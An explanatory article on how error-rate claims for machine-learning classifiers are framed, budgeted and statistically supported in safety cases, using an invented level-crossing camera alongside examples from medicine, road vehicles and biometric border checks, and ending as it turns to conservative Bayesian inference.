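# Evidence for error-rate claims in safety cases for machine learning: medicine, transport and border control

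## What does an error-rate claim in a safety case say?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write it, and a regulator or independent assessor reads it to decide whether the system may go into service. The nuclear power, rail, defence and aerospace industries have long used safety cases. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists medical devices and air traffic control among the fields whose standards or regulations now call for them.

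Developers of conventional software write a detailed specification and check the code against it, but for a trained classifier they replace most of that specification with labelled examples. Nobody can tell from inspecting the finished model how it will classify a new image, so the safety argument relies heavily on testing. An error-rate claim is a statement, based on the measured error rate, that a component makes a specified type of error at no more than a stated rate, under stated conditions and with stated confidence. "Component" means the trained model and its immediate processing, not the whole system that acts on its output.

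In an invented example, a camera watches a railway level crossing. Each time the barriers come down, a component labels the closure "clear", "person", "vehicle" or "animal", and the signal lets the train through only if the label is "clear". The dangerous error is labelling a closure "clear" when something is on the crossing. The opposite error, such as labelling a closure "person" when the crossing is empty, delays a train.

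### Claims, evidence and context

Nobody can test "the crossing is acceptably safe" directly, so the author has to break it into smaller claims until a piece of evidence can support or refute each one. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing at the London firm Adelard for the British defence laboratory Dstl, use the term "concretion" for a step that defines some aspect of a claim more precisely. Error-rate claims usually come about this way, as when "the camera reliably detects obstacles" becomes a figure for how often it misses them.

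Two notations for laying out such arguments are in common use. One, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. Its reference text is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). In a GSN diagram, rectangles contain claims, called goals. A parallelogram (a strategy) explains how smaller goals support a larger one, and a circle (a solution) points to an item of evidence such as a test report. Context, assumptions and justifications are attached at the side.

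Those side boxes matter for error rates because a claim can hold only in a specified context. The context that an author attaches to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it, and so does an assumption, which SCSC defines as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. If the case for the invented crossing assumes "the lens is clean", the measured miss rate does not support the claim when the lens is dirty, however many images the testers ran.

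The other notation is Adelard's. Its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach to supporting the claim, and evidence as a reference to a document. Adelard treats the argument box as optional where the link is obvious. Bloomfield and colleagues add side claims, which justify why the material below is enough, and "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, such as the invented camera missing a cyclist in a trial. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim, as when every test image dates from July. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, treats GSN and trees of claims as similar techniques, and the choice hardly matters for an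 error rate.

Neither notation ensures that an argument is good. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that the diagram's contents are true. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, the international standard for assurance cases (which include safety cases), sets requirements for the existence and structure of a case's contents but not for their quality, so a case can conform fully and still rely on a worthless number.

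### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a York method for building the part of a safety case that covers a trained component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), with a reusable argument pattern for each stage. Paterson and colleagues later applied it to a car that must recognise stop signs.

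1. Safety assurance scoping. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and decide which of them fall on the component, given the rest of the design and the environment. For the car, the detector must correctly detect any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames where a sign stands within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign with a probability below 1% in each frame, and it must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

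2. Requirements assurance. The team translates these into quantities that a developer can measure on a model. There must be requirements for performance and for robustness, which means working when inputs differ somewhat from the training data, through fog or glare for instance. Experts or simulations then check that the translation has kept the original intent.

3. Data management. The team specifies what data it needs under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then collects three separate sets: one for development, one for internal testing and one for verification. In the stop-sign example the images come from Germany and the car drives in Britain, so somebody has to find and remove the signs that British roads do not have.

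4. Model learning. Developers train many candidate models, keep a log of their decisions, try the candidates on the internal test data and pick one. Several may meet the requirements, and the choice between them is then a trade between missed signs and phantom ones.

5. Model verification. People independent of the developers test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, and they look for difficult but realistic cases. They may add mathematical proofs about small changes to the input, though Paterson and colleagues concede that these techniques do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use.

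6. Model deployment. The team installs the model on its real hardware, checks that the assumptions made during development still hold, repeats tests there and plans how to monitor the component in use.

The error rate has a definite place in the resulting argument. In outline, and leaving out the branches on deployment, the claims run like this:

- The component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.
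  - The machine learning requirements are a valid development of those safety requirements.
  - The trained model satisfies the machine learning requirements.
    - It satisfies the performance requirements. (The error-rate claim sits here, with the verification results as evidence.)
    - It satisfies the robustness requirements.

Other claims support the performance claim. To show that its data are sufficient, the team claims that it asked for the right data and that the data it got are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For verification, it also claims that the test data suit the operating context and that the test platform resembles the real one. These claims are easy to skip, but getting them wrong can have serious consequences. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would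 use it on women too. The model's impressive overall accuracy was weak support for any claim about female patients.

In an earlier version of the argument, *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues say the claim should be that the model meets its safety requirements in the defined operating context, rather than that it performs well.

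### Kinds of error, and why accuracy is not a safety claim

A miss is a failure to report something that is present, and a false alarm is a report of something that is absent. Medical researchers more often report the rates of correct results. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it passes. The miss rate is therefore one minus the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate is one minus the specificity.

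Border systems compare two images to decide whether they show the same person. They make a false match when they accept two different people as one, and a false non-match when they fail to recognise that both images show the same person. Which error is dangerous depends on how the system is used. At a gate that compares a traveller with a passport photograph, a false match admits an impostor, whereas in a search against a list of wanted people, a false non-match lets a wanted person go undetected.

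Suppose testers of the invented crossing camera record 10,000 closures and sort them by what was actually at the crossing. All the counts are invented too.

| Really there | "clear" | "person" | "vehicle" | "animal" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,702 | 50 | 20 | 28 | 9,800 |
| Person | 12 | 100 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 1 | 58 | 0 | 60 |
| Animal | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A table of this kind is called a confusion matrix. The correct labels lie on its diagonal and add up to 9,870, so the accuracy is 98.7%. That figure mostly reflects the fact that the crossing is nearly always empty, since a broken component that answered "clear" every time would still score 98.0%.

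The 20 misses are in the "clear" column: 12 people, 1 vehicle and 7 animals. Out of 200 obstructed closures, that is a miss rate of 10%, which would be far too high. Accuracy gives these misses the same weight as the six people whom the component classified as animals, even though the train still stops for those six.

Hawkins and colleagues make the same point with road signs. Reading a 40 mph limit as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70. They also reproduce an evaluation of a model that sorts eye patients into urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation. The model put 13 urgent cases into "routine", and one of the human specialists put 20 there. An overall score would not show how often each made this dangerous error. Developers can also move the threshold at which the model classifies a case as urgent, which gives fewer misses but more false alarms, or the reverse. They can therefore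 make either rate alone look as good as they like.

### The parts of a well-formed claim

For the invented crossing, a complete claim might read as follows, with every figure a placeholder:

> Version 2.1 of the component, running on the installed camera unit, labels as "clear" at most 1 in 1,000 of the closures in which a person, vehicle or animal is between the barriers. This limit holds with 95% confidence at floodlit full-barrier crossings, by day or night, when visibility is above 100 metres.

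It is ugly, and each clause is there because leaving it out would let a reader take the number for something else.

**Which error.** The claim covers one error, reporting "clear" when something is there. False alarms need a second claim. Published examples are often less specific. One sample requirement in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues is that a component identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy has its ordinary meaning and the area is empty in 95% of images, a component that never reports anybody passes. Paterson and colleagues observe that a single threshold is rarely enough for safety, but they set one for stop signs, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This metric combines missed signs, phantom signs and misplaced boxes, so different mixtures of the three can produce the same 0.90. Paterson and colleagues also require a separate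 demonstration that the original three requirements hold, and the safety argument rests mainly on that demonstration. They say that how to define precise metrics is still an open question.

**An error rate depends on the unit counted.** The 20 invented misses are 1 in 10 obstructed closures, 1 in 500 closures of any kind, and about 1 in 490 "clear" labels. A safety case that said only "misses 1 in 500" would be correct, even though the camera overlooks a tenth of all obstacles. Rates per image, per patient, per crossing and per hour can differ just as widely. The stop-sign requirement of 95% of frames is also ambiguous. Suppose twenty signs are each in view for the same number of frames, and a detector sees nineteen of them in every frame and the twentieth in none. It has detected signs in 95% of frames, but the car drives through the twentieth sign's junction without stopping. The detector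 meets the requirement if the frames are counted all together and fails it if they are counted sign by sign, and the wording allows both.

**Operating conditions** are the environment, users and inputs for which the author makes the claim. Transport engineers call them the operational design domain, and the nearest term in medicine is intended use. The author has to decide, for example, whether they include snow at the invented crossing. A list of conditions does not give the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs. The overall error rate depends on that profile. If the invented camera moved to a farm crossing where the frequencies of animals and people were reversed, with 120 animals to 20 people, the overall rate would rise from 10% to 22.5% even if the miss rate for each class stayed the same. Verification data in AMLAS over-represent hard cases by design, so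 an error rate measured on them is not yet an estimate of the rate in service.

**For which classes**

A pooled rate can hide a high error rate for one class. In the table, the component misses under 2% of vehicles but 35% of animals. Some inputs may also fall outside every class, because supervised learning, as Paterson and colleagues describe it, maps inputs to a pre-defined set of labels. Testers usually score the result as if every input belonged to one of those labels, an assumption called the closed class set. A fallen tree on the invented crossing belongs to no class on the list, so the claim as worded does not cover it.

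**Confidence level.** No misses in ten obstructed closures and no misses in ten thousand both give an observed error rate of zero, but the larger test is much stronger evidence. A confidence bound reflects this difference. It is the highest error rate compatible with the test results at a chosen confidence level, and it determines how many tests a claim needs. None of the three stop-sign requirements includes a confidence level, so a reader cannot tell how much testing would meet them. A confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. Bloomfield and colleagues record other doubts, such as wrong assumptions, separately as defeaters. This seems right, because testing on more images from July cannot resolve a doubt about how the system performs in January.

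An error-rate claim applies to a **specific software version**. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data make different errors. Hardware can also affect the error rate. In the stop-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one the developers used, and the conversion stores the model's weights at lower resolution, which may reduce performance. Paterson and colleagues have the team repeat the verification on the deployed version, because the first error rate was measured on a different model from the one in the car.

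## How does a safety target for the whole system become an error rate for the model?

The "1 in 1,000" in the claim for the invented crossing was a placeholder. In a real safety case, engineers first decide how much risk the whole system may pose, then work out how much of that risk each component may cause, which is the component's budget. A miss rate of 5% may be acceptable in one design and lethal in another, so a model's score alone cannot show whether the model is good enough.

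### Choosing the target at the top

Someone has to decide how safe the system must be. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) finds no commonly accepted answer for systems with learned components, but it lists several principles that developers can borrow from older regulation.

The safety target could require the system to do at least as well as a person. Researchers have studied targets for self-driving cars that range from matching human drivers to being a hundred times safer, and Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many systems. Using this benchmark requires knowing how often people err at the same task in the same conditions. At the invented crossing, the system would be compared with a signaller watching a screen, and nobody may ever have counted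 how often the signaller misses something.

French railway law instead requires a new technical system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks makers of many new medical devices to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Both rules depend on a comparable predecessor with an acceptable record. If the crossing had no obstacle detection before, almost any error rate would be enough to match the old system.

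Under the British legal principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), developers must keep reducing risk until further effort would be unreasonable. ALARP sets no numerical limit, and the best classifier anyone can reasonably build may still be too dangerous to use. The minimum endogenous mortality principle leads to a numerical limit, because it requires that a new system not add significantly to the death rate of the group least likely to die of natural causes. It does not specify how much of the permitted increase any one technology may account for.

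In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) use two of these principles in one safety case. They argue in one branch that the component meets a numerical target and in the other that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable. They keep the second branch because the target may be lax. A warning that backs up a human operator does some good even if it often fails to sound, so its target could be undemanding, and developers who had only that target could stop while the product still had faults that were easy to remove.

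Suppose the limit for the invented crossing is one wrong "clear" on an obstructed crossing per million closures. With 100 closures a day, a system that just meets the limit would make this error on average about once in 27 years at a single crossing, but once every ten days across a network of 1,000 such crossings. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs to know how many crossings will use the system.

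### From hazard to budget

Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of specialists takes each thing the system should do and applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to find ways it could go wrong. At the crossing, applying "no" to "the component reports obstacles" gives a missed obstacle. A deviation can have several causes and consequences, so the team then writes out each chain of events. For example, low sun dazzles the camera, the component reports "clear", and the signal lets the train through.

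These chains go into a fault tree, a diagram in which logic gates connect the dangerous outcome at the top to the failures of individual parts at the bottom. At an AND gate, every event below has to happen, so the probabilities multiply if the events are independent. At an OR gate, any one event is enough, so small probabilities roughly add. Engineers can calculate upwards from known failure rates or downwards from a limit on the dangerous outcome. A limit can be divided among the parts in many ways, so Dong and colleagues try different allocations until they find a practical one. If the model cannot meet its share, the developers retrain it or improve another part.

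Putting a model into a fault tree at all is a departure from custom. As Kläs and colleagues explain, safety standards set no probability targets for software, because software in a given state always gives the same output for the same input. With a classifier, however, there is still chance in which input comes next. Dong and colleagues define the relevant figure, the probability of misclassification per random input, as

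λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the model misclassifies input x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the operational profile written as a probability density. For a safety budget, only the dangerous misclassifications count.

Suppose that in service one closure in 1,000 of the invented crossing is obstructed. The tree then has a single AND gate below the top event:

- Wrong "clear" on an obstructed crossing (at most 1 in 1,000,000 closures)
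  - Something is on the crossing (1 in 1,000 closures)
  - The whole system misses it (at most *m*)

Since 1/1,000 × *m* may not exceed 1/1,000,000, the system may miss at most 1 obstruction in 1,000. This limit depends heavily on how often people, vehicles and animals get in the way. In the testers' invented recordings, obstructions were more common, at 1 closure in 50. If they were that common in service, the system could miss only 1 in 20,000.

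A camera working alone would have to miss no more than 1 obstruction in 1,000, and the one in the table missed 1 in 10. So the designers add a radar that misses 1 in 50, and the signal stays red if either sensor reports something. If the two fail independently, the camera's miss rate *c* has to satisfy *c* × 1/50 ≤ 1/1,000, which allows it to miss up to 5% of obstructions. A fairly ordinary classifier can therefore support a demanding claim about the system. However, more trains are delayed, because a false alarm from either sensor is enough to stop one.

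### When both sensors fail together

Now suppose that in 0.05% of obstructed closures some shared cause, such as heavy wet snow, defeats both sensors at once. With *s* for the rate of these shared failures, and the other two rates counting only the remaining misses, the condition becomes approximately

*s* + *c* × 1/50 ≤ 1/1,000

Half of the limit is already used up without any mistakes by the camera, so the camera's error budget falls from 5% to 2.5%. The other rows are calculated the same way.

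| Obstructed closures in which both fail from a shared cause | Camera may miss |
|---|---|
| none | 5% |
| 0.02% | 4% |
| 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 0.08% | 1% |
| 0.1% | nothing |

In the last row, even a perfect camera would leave no margin, and if shared failures were any more frequent, the claim would fail with any camera.

Shared causes include a common power supply, a detection zone that an engineer has drawn wrongly for both sensors, and mud on a shared housing. But two sensors with no equipment in common can still fail together. In the earlier table, the camera missed 10% of all obstructions but 35% of animals. Suppose the radar detects every person and vehicle but misses one animal in five, independently of whether the camera misses it. Animals make up a tenth of the obstructions, so the radar's overall miss rate is 1 in 50, as before. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that both sensors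 miss 0.2% of obstructions. But they both miss 7% of the animals (35% × 20%), which is 0.7% of all obstructions, or three and a half times the prediction. The prediction is too low because both sensors miss animals more often than other obstructions, so their failures are not independent over all obstructions.

If nobody knows how the two sensors' misses depend on each other, the only safe assumption is that the other sensor might miss everything the better one misses. The camera can then miss no more than 0.1%, the same limit as without the radar. Assuming independence raises that limit to 5%.

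Testing can't easily replace that assumption. Testers would need more obstructed closures to show that shared failures stay below 0.05% than to show that the complete system meets its own limit of 0.1%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard independence as impossible to validate. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, take the more cautious course of accounting for dependent failures when they plan tests of car sensors.

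Designers can remove some of the shared causes. Describing its own design in *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, Mobileye says it runs one fleet of development cars with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar (ranging by laser), then combines the two subsystems in the finished car. Keeping the subsystems apart should prevent a bug in one from disabling the other, but both will still meet the same pedestrian half hidden behind a van. Two sensors also don't always duplicate each other. In *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues use the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that each supply only part of the information. If the crossing's radar could not detect animals, the camera would have no backup for them.

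### Successive frames

A camera also captures many frames of the same scene, but treating them as separate sensors can make the system look safer than it is. Suppose the invented component misses an obstacle in 20% of frames, and the system overlooks the obstacle only if the component misses it in five consecutive frames. If the errors were independent, this would happen in 0.2⁵ of cases, or about 0.03%.

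But neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If the camera misses a man in a dark coat against a dark hedge, it will probably miss him again a tenth of a second later. Suppose that in 2% of obstructed closures a lasting condition like this makes the camera miss the obstruction in every frame, while the average miss rate over all frames stays at 20%. The system then misses about 2% of obstructions, more than sixty times the first figure. Taking fifty frames instead of five would not help, because the condition would affect all of them. Dong and colleagues' definition of λ also treats successive inputs as independent, so it does not account for runs of errors.

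Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, therefore wants requirements to limit the number of consecutive errors as well as the average rate, because software can filter out scattered errors more easily than long runs. In his example, a pedestrian detector must correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, at a rate high enough to avoid collisions. Engineers have to set N and the rate for the particular vehicle.

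### Combining tests with measures in operation

Test results are often the only numbers in the argument for a model. Kläs and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, object that this can err in both directions. It gives no credit for checks that catch errors in service, and it ignores wrong labels and use outside the intended conditions. They put all of these into one inequality:

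*P* ≤ *t*(1 − *o* − *d*) + *o*(1 − *g*)

*P* is the probability of a dangerous error that reaches the rest of the system without a warning. The upper confidence bound on the dangerous error rate in tests is *t*, and *o* is the probability that the component is operating outside its intended conditions. A runtime check flags at least a share *d* of the dangerous errors, and a second check recognises a share *g* of the uses outside the intended conditions. (Strictly, the first bracket should be (1 − *o*)(1 − *d*), but with the figures below the difference is negligible.)

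Their example is a component that looks for stop signs on public streets in Germany. The probability that it overlooks a sign without warning must be at most 0.002, and they ask for 99.99% confidence in the statistics.

1. With tests alone, *t* may be as high as 0.002. On 100,000 images that contain stop signs, the component has to miss fewer than 149, rather than 200, because the confidence level requires a margin.

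2. The car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues put the probability of such use at 0.0005. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, so they assume that the component always fails there. That leaves 0.0015 for *t*.

3. A runtime check flags 85 out of about 200 dangerous errors. That is 42.5%, but at the required confidence they can count on only 30%. The allowance rises to 0.0021.

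4. Satellite positioning reveals when the car has left Germany. If this accounts for half of the use outside the intended conditions, and the check works 99% of the time, then *g* is 0.495 and *t* may reach 0.0025.

5. People mislabel some test images. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the worst case is that each wrong label hides a dangerous error. The allowance then drops by 0.001 at every step, to 0.0015 with all the measures in place. With tests alone, the component may now miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

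In the last step, one wrong label in a thousand uses up half of the original target. *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, a poster on the same method by Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, is even stricter. It assumes that the runtime check catches none of the errors hidden by wrong labels, which lowers the final allowance to about 0.0011 with the same figures. That seems the better choice, since nobody can have measured how well the check works on errors that the test data do not reveal.

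All these figures are illustrative, and their quality varies. Tests support *t* and *d*, but *o* usually needs expert judgement as well as data. *o* also acts like the shared failures at the crossing, because if it were 0.002 and nothing detected such use, even a model with no errors in its tests would have no margin left. Kläs and colleagues recommend software that recognises unfamiliar inputs, but they doubt that a safety case should put a number on its benefit, because no representative sample of unfamiliar inputs exists to test it on.

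### Where the errors come from

Burton, at another Fraunhofer institute, asks what produces the errors. In his causal model, a cause such as a gap in the training data gives the trained model an "insufficiency", a weakness that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The model then gives a wrong output, which becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it. For example, the training images for the invented crossing might not show anyone lying down. This weakness would do no harm until somebody fell between the barriers, and the radar might still detect that person.

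Engineers can break this chain in several places, and Burton groups the evidence accordingly. One kind is direct measurement of the failure rate, which he considers insufficient by itself because nobody can know the operational profile perfectly for an environment as complex as road traffic. He therefore adds evidence about the model's weaknesses, including how its errors cluster, which conditions trigger them and how well it withstands small changes to the input. He judges measures in operation by the share of each type of error they catch. If the evidence is still not convincing enough, engineers change the design, for example by improving the training data or narrowing the operating conditions, and start the cycle again.

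The categories depend on each other. In Burton's example, later processing can filter out many phantom pedestrians, so the developers can accept more of them in exchange for missing fewer real pedestrians. Some misses may have no effective check during operation, so the design has to prevent them.

Burton gives no formula for combining all this into one probability. He describes the step from the evidence to the actual failure rate as a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the same institute, helps explain the lack of a formula by arguing that a probability is measurable only when people know the range of possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. A team that may have overlooked a whole type of hazard does not know that range, so the paper calls for qualitative arguments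 alongside the numbers. The Fraunhofer inequality is still useful if readers can tell which of its terms are measurements and which are judgements.

### Should confidence rest on the guard or on the model?

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather not rely on the model's error rate at all. From what they call a dependability perspective, engineers can justify confidence in a critical part only if they understand how it works and fails, and nobody understands a large trained network that well. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the same objection to a vehicle's picture of its surroundings, arguing that nobody can assure its accuracy when machine learning produces it. The remedy is to treat the network as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards, which are separate and preferably simpler parts that check its output and can override it. *AI Assurance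 Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

Dong and colleagues look for direct evidence about the model instead. They estimate the operational profile from collected data, take small regions around known images, and estimate what share of the slightly altered images in each region the model gets wrong. Weighting each share by how often its region occurs in operation gives an estimate of λ. The method needs the correct label for every altered image, so they use the original image's label, based on the observation that images of different classes in real datasets lie too far apart for a small alteration to turn one into another. They also warn that robustness alone proves little, since a classifier that answers "dog" to everything is perfectly robust however often it is wrong.

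A guard also has to perceive its surroundings, which is the best objection to relying on one. Checking whether a braking command exceeds a limit takes a few lines of ordinary code, but checking whether a crossing is empty is the same perception problem the model was meant to solve. Kläs and colleagues say that it is often hardly possible to take the learned component off the safety-critical path altogether. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this in 2025 by allowing a guard to use machine learning, as long as it differs from the system it checks. Such a guard needs its own error-rate claim and an argument about failures the two might share.

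The best argument for adding a guard is that its job can be easier than the model's. A radar guard doesn't have to tell a cow from a car. It only has to detect that something is there, and engineers can analyse and test such a narrow function more thoroughly. The direct evidence for the model also has a gap. If none of the original images contains a fallen tree, testing more small alterations of those images won't show how the model handles one.

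Which side is right about the invented crossing depends on how reliable the radar guard is. If the radar missed at most 1 obstruction in 1,000, the two sensors together could not miss more than that, however bad the camera was and however closely their failures coincided. The safety case would need neither a miss rate for the camera nor an assumption of independence, and Bloomfield and Rushby would be right. But the radar misses 1 in 50, so the engineers still have to show that the camera's miss rate stays within its limit of a few per cent and that the two sensors rarely fail together.

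## How many tests does a claim need?

The camera at the invented crossing may miss at most 1 obstruction in 1,000 if it works alone, or a few per cent if the radar backs it up. To support either figure, testers must test it on enough obstructed closures that a worse camera would almost certainly have missed at least one.

### Tests without a miss

Suppose the camera's true miss rate is *p* and the closures are independent, so that one result makes no other result more or less likely. The camera then detects the obstruction in all of *n* closures with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be no more than some small α, because otherwise a bad camera could easily pass by luck. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α for *n* gives

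n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. With *p* at 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a required test of 2,995 obstructed closures without a miss. A camera that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass this test only 5% of the time, and a worse camera would pass less often.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. This is the "rule of three". Conversely, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

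If 1 closure in 1,000 is obstructed in service, testers who wait for obstructions to occur need about three million closures to observe 3,000 of them. At 100 closures a day, that would take 82 years at one crossing. Testers could stage obstructions instead, provided the staged ones resemble real ones.

With the radar, the camera needs fewer tests, but the system as a whole needs more. A camera with a budget of 5% needs only 59 obstructed closures without a miss, and one with a budget of 2.5% needs 119. Supporting the radar's figure of 1 miss in 50 takes another 149. To show that shared failures stay below 0.05%, testers need 5,990 obstructed closures in which the two sensors never fail together, twice the original 2,995.

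Raising the confidence level requires far fewer extra tests than lowering the error-rate limit. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence raises the number of tests needed from 2,995 to 9,206, roughly three times as many, whereas an error-rate limit ten times lower needs ten times as many.

A test that allows no misses can also fail good cameras. A camera that misses 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. For a 95% chance, its true miss rate would have to be about 1 in 58,000. Developers who don't expect to beat the limit by that much should plan a longer test that allows some misses.

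### What each miss costs

With *k* misses in *n* closures, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, is the miss rate *p* at which *k* or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* closures are the misses. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this bound to test control software they can observe only from outside. They prefer it to the common bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable for error rates near zero. The bound requires independent trials, so they restart their simulator with fresh random conditions for each one.

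Solving the equation for *n* gives the number of obstructed closures needed for 95% confidence:

| Misses observed | Limit 1 in 1,000 | Limit 2.5% | Limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 119 | 59 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 188 | 93 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 250 | 124 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 308 | 153 |
| 5 | 10,511 | 418 | 208 |

The first miss increases the number of tests needed by more than half, and each later miss adds slightly fewer. The camera in the earlier confusion matrix, with 20 misses in 200 tests, has an upper bound of about 14% on its miss rate, so it fails even the 5% budget.

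Testers have to choose a column and a row before they start. Suppose they plan 2,995 closures, see one miss and extend the test to 4,742. A camera that misses 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Ray and Thakkar (2026) avoid this problem in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* by using bounds that stay valid whenever testing stops, but these require somewhat more tests.

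Testers of biometric systems such as face recognition often use the "rule of 30". They need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. This is because a count of rare, independent errors typically varies by about its square root from one test to the next. The square root of 30 is about 5.5, or 18% of 30, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 times as far, to about 30%.

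At a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, observing thirty misses takes about 30,000 obstructed closures, ten times as many as the rule of three requires. The extra testing gives an estimate of the miss rate, whereas the rule of three only shows that the rate is below a limit. For a false match rate of 1 in a million, the rule of 30 requires about 30 million comparisons between different people. Those comparisons must also be independent, and they are not if the same faces appear in thousands of them.

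### Why testing alone runs out

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. If each mile counts as one test, then by the zero-failure formula self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. When the study appeared, no developer had logged much more than a million miles.

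*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock. By its account, showing that self-driving cars have a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers takes about five billion miles of driving. Cars with that lower rate would cause about 43 deaths over that distance. By the reasoning behind the rule of 30, 43 deaths give an estimate of the rate to within about 25%, which is just enough to distinguish it from the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

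Two 1993 papers, one by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini and the other by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, had reached similar conclusions about software. For critical aircraft functions, the usual target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. Testing on a thousand computers in parallel would still take over three centuries.

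Littlewood and Strigini also showed that an assessor who has watched a system run for some time without a failure, and knows nothing else about it, can give it only about an even chance of running equally long again without a failure. Butler and Finelli considered whether several separately written versions of a program could solve the problem, and concluded that nobody can establish by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates. The same difficulty applies to the camera and the radar.

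The RAND result holds only if the accident-free driving is the only evidence and neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini explains in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Conservative Bayesian inference relaxes the first condition.

### Two meanings of "95% confidence"

So far, 95% confidence has been a property of the test. A camera whose miss rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. This is classical confidence, and it does not mean that a camera that passes is 95% likely to have a miss rate within the limit.

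Suppose a supplier delivers 100 cameras. Ten miss 1 obstruction in 10,000, and the other 90 miss just over 1 in 1,000. Testers show each camera 2,995 obstructed closures and accept those that miss none. About seven good cameras and four or five bad ones pass. About 38% of the accepted cameras are bad, even though the test passes only about 5% of bad cameras, as intended.

Bayesian confidence is the probability that this particular camera meets the limit, given the test results and a "prior", which is how likely the assessor thought each possible miss rate was before the test. In the example it is about 62%. This probability is closer to what most readers of a safety case want to know, but the prior is usually unknown. In the example, the supplier's stock provided one. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

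### Conservative Bayesian inference

A full prior assigns a probability to every range of possible miss rates, far more than an assessor can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. Zhao and colleagues extended it to tests that include failures.

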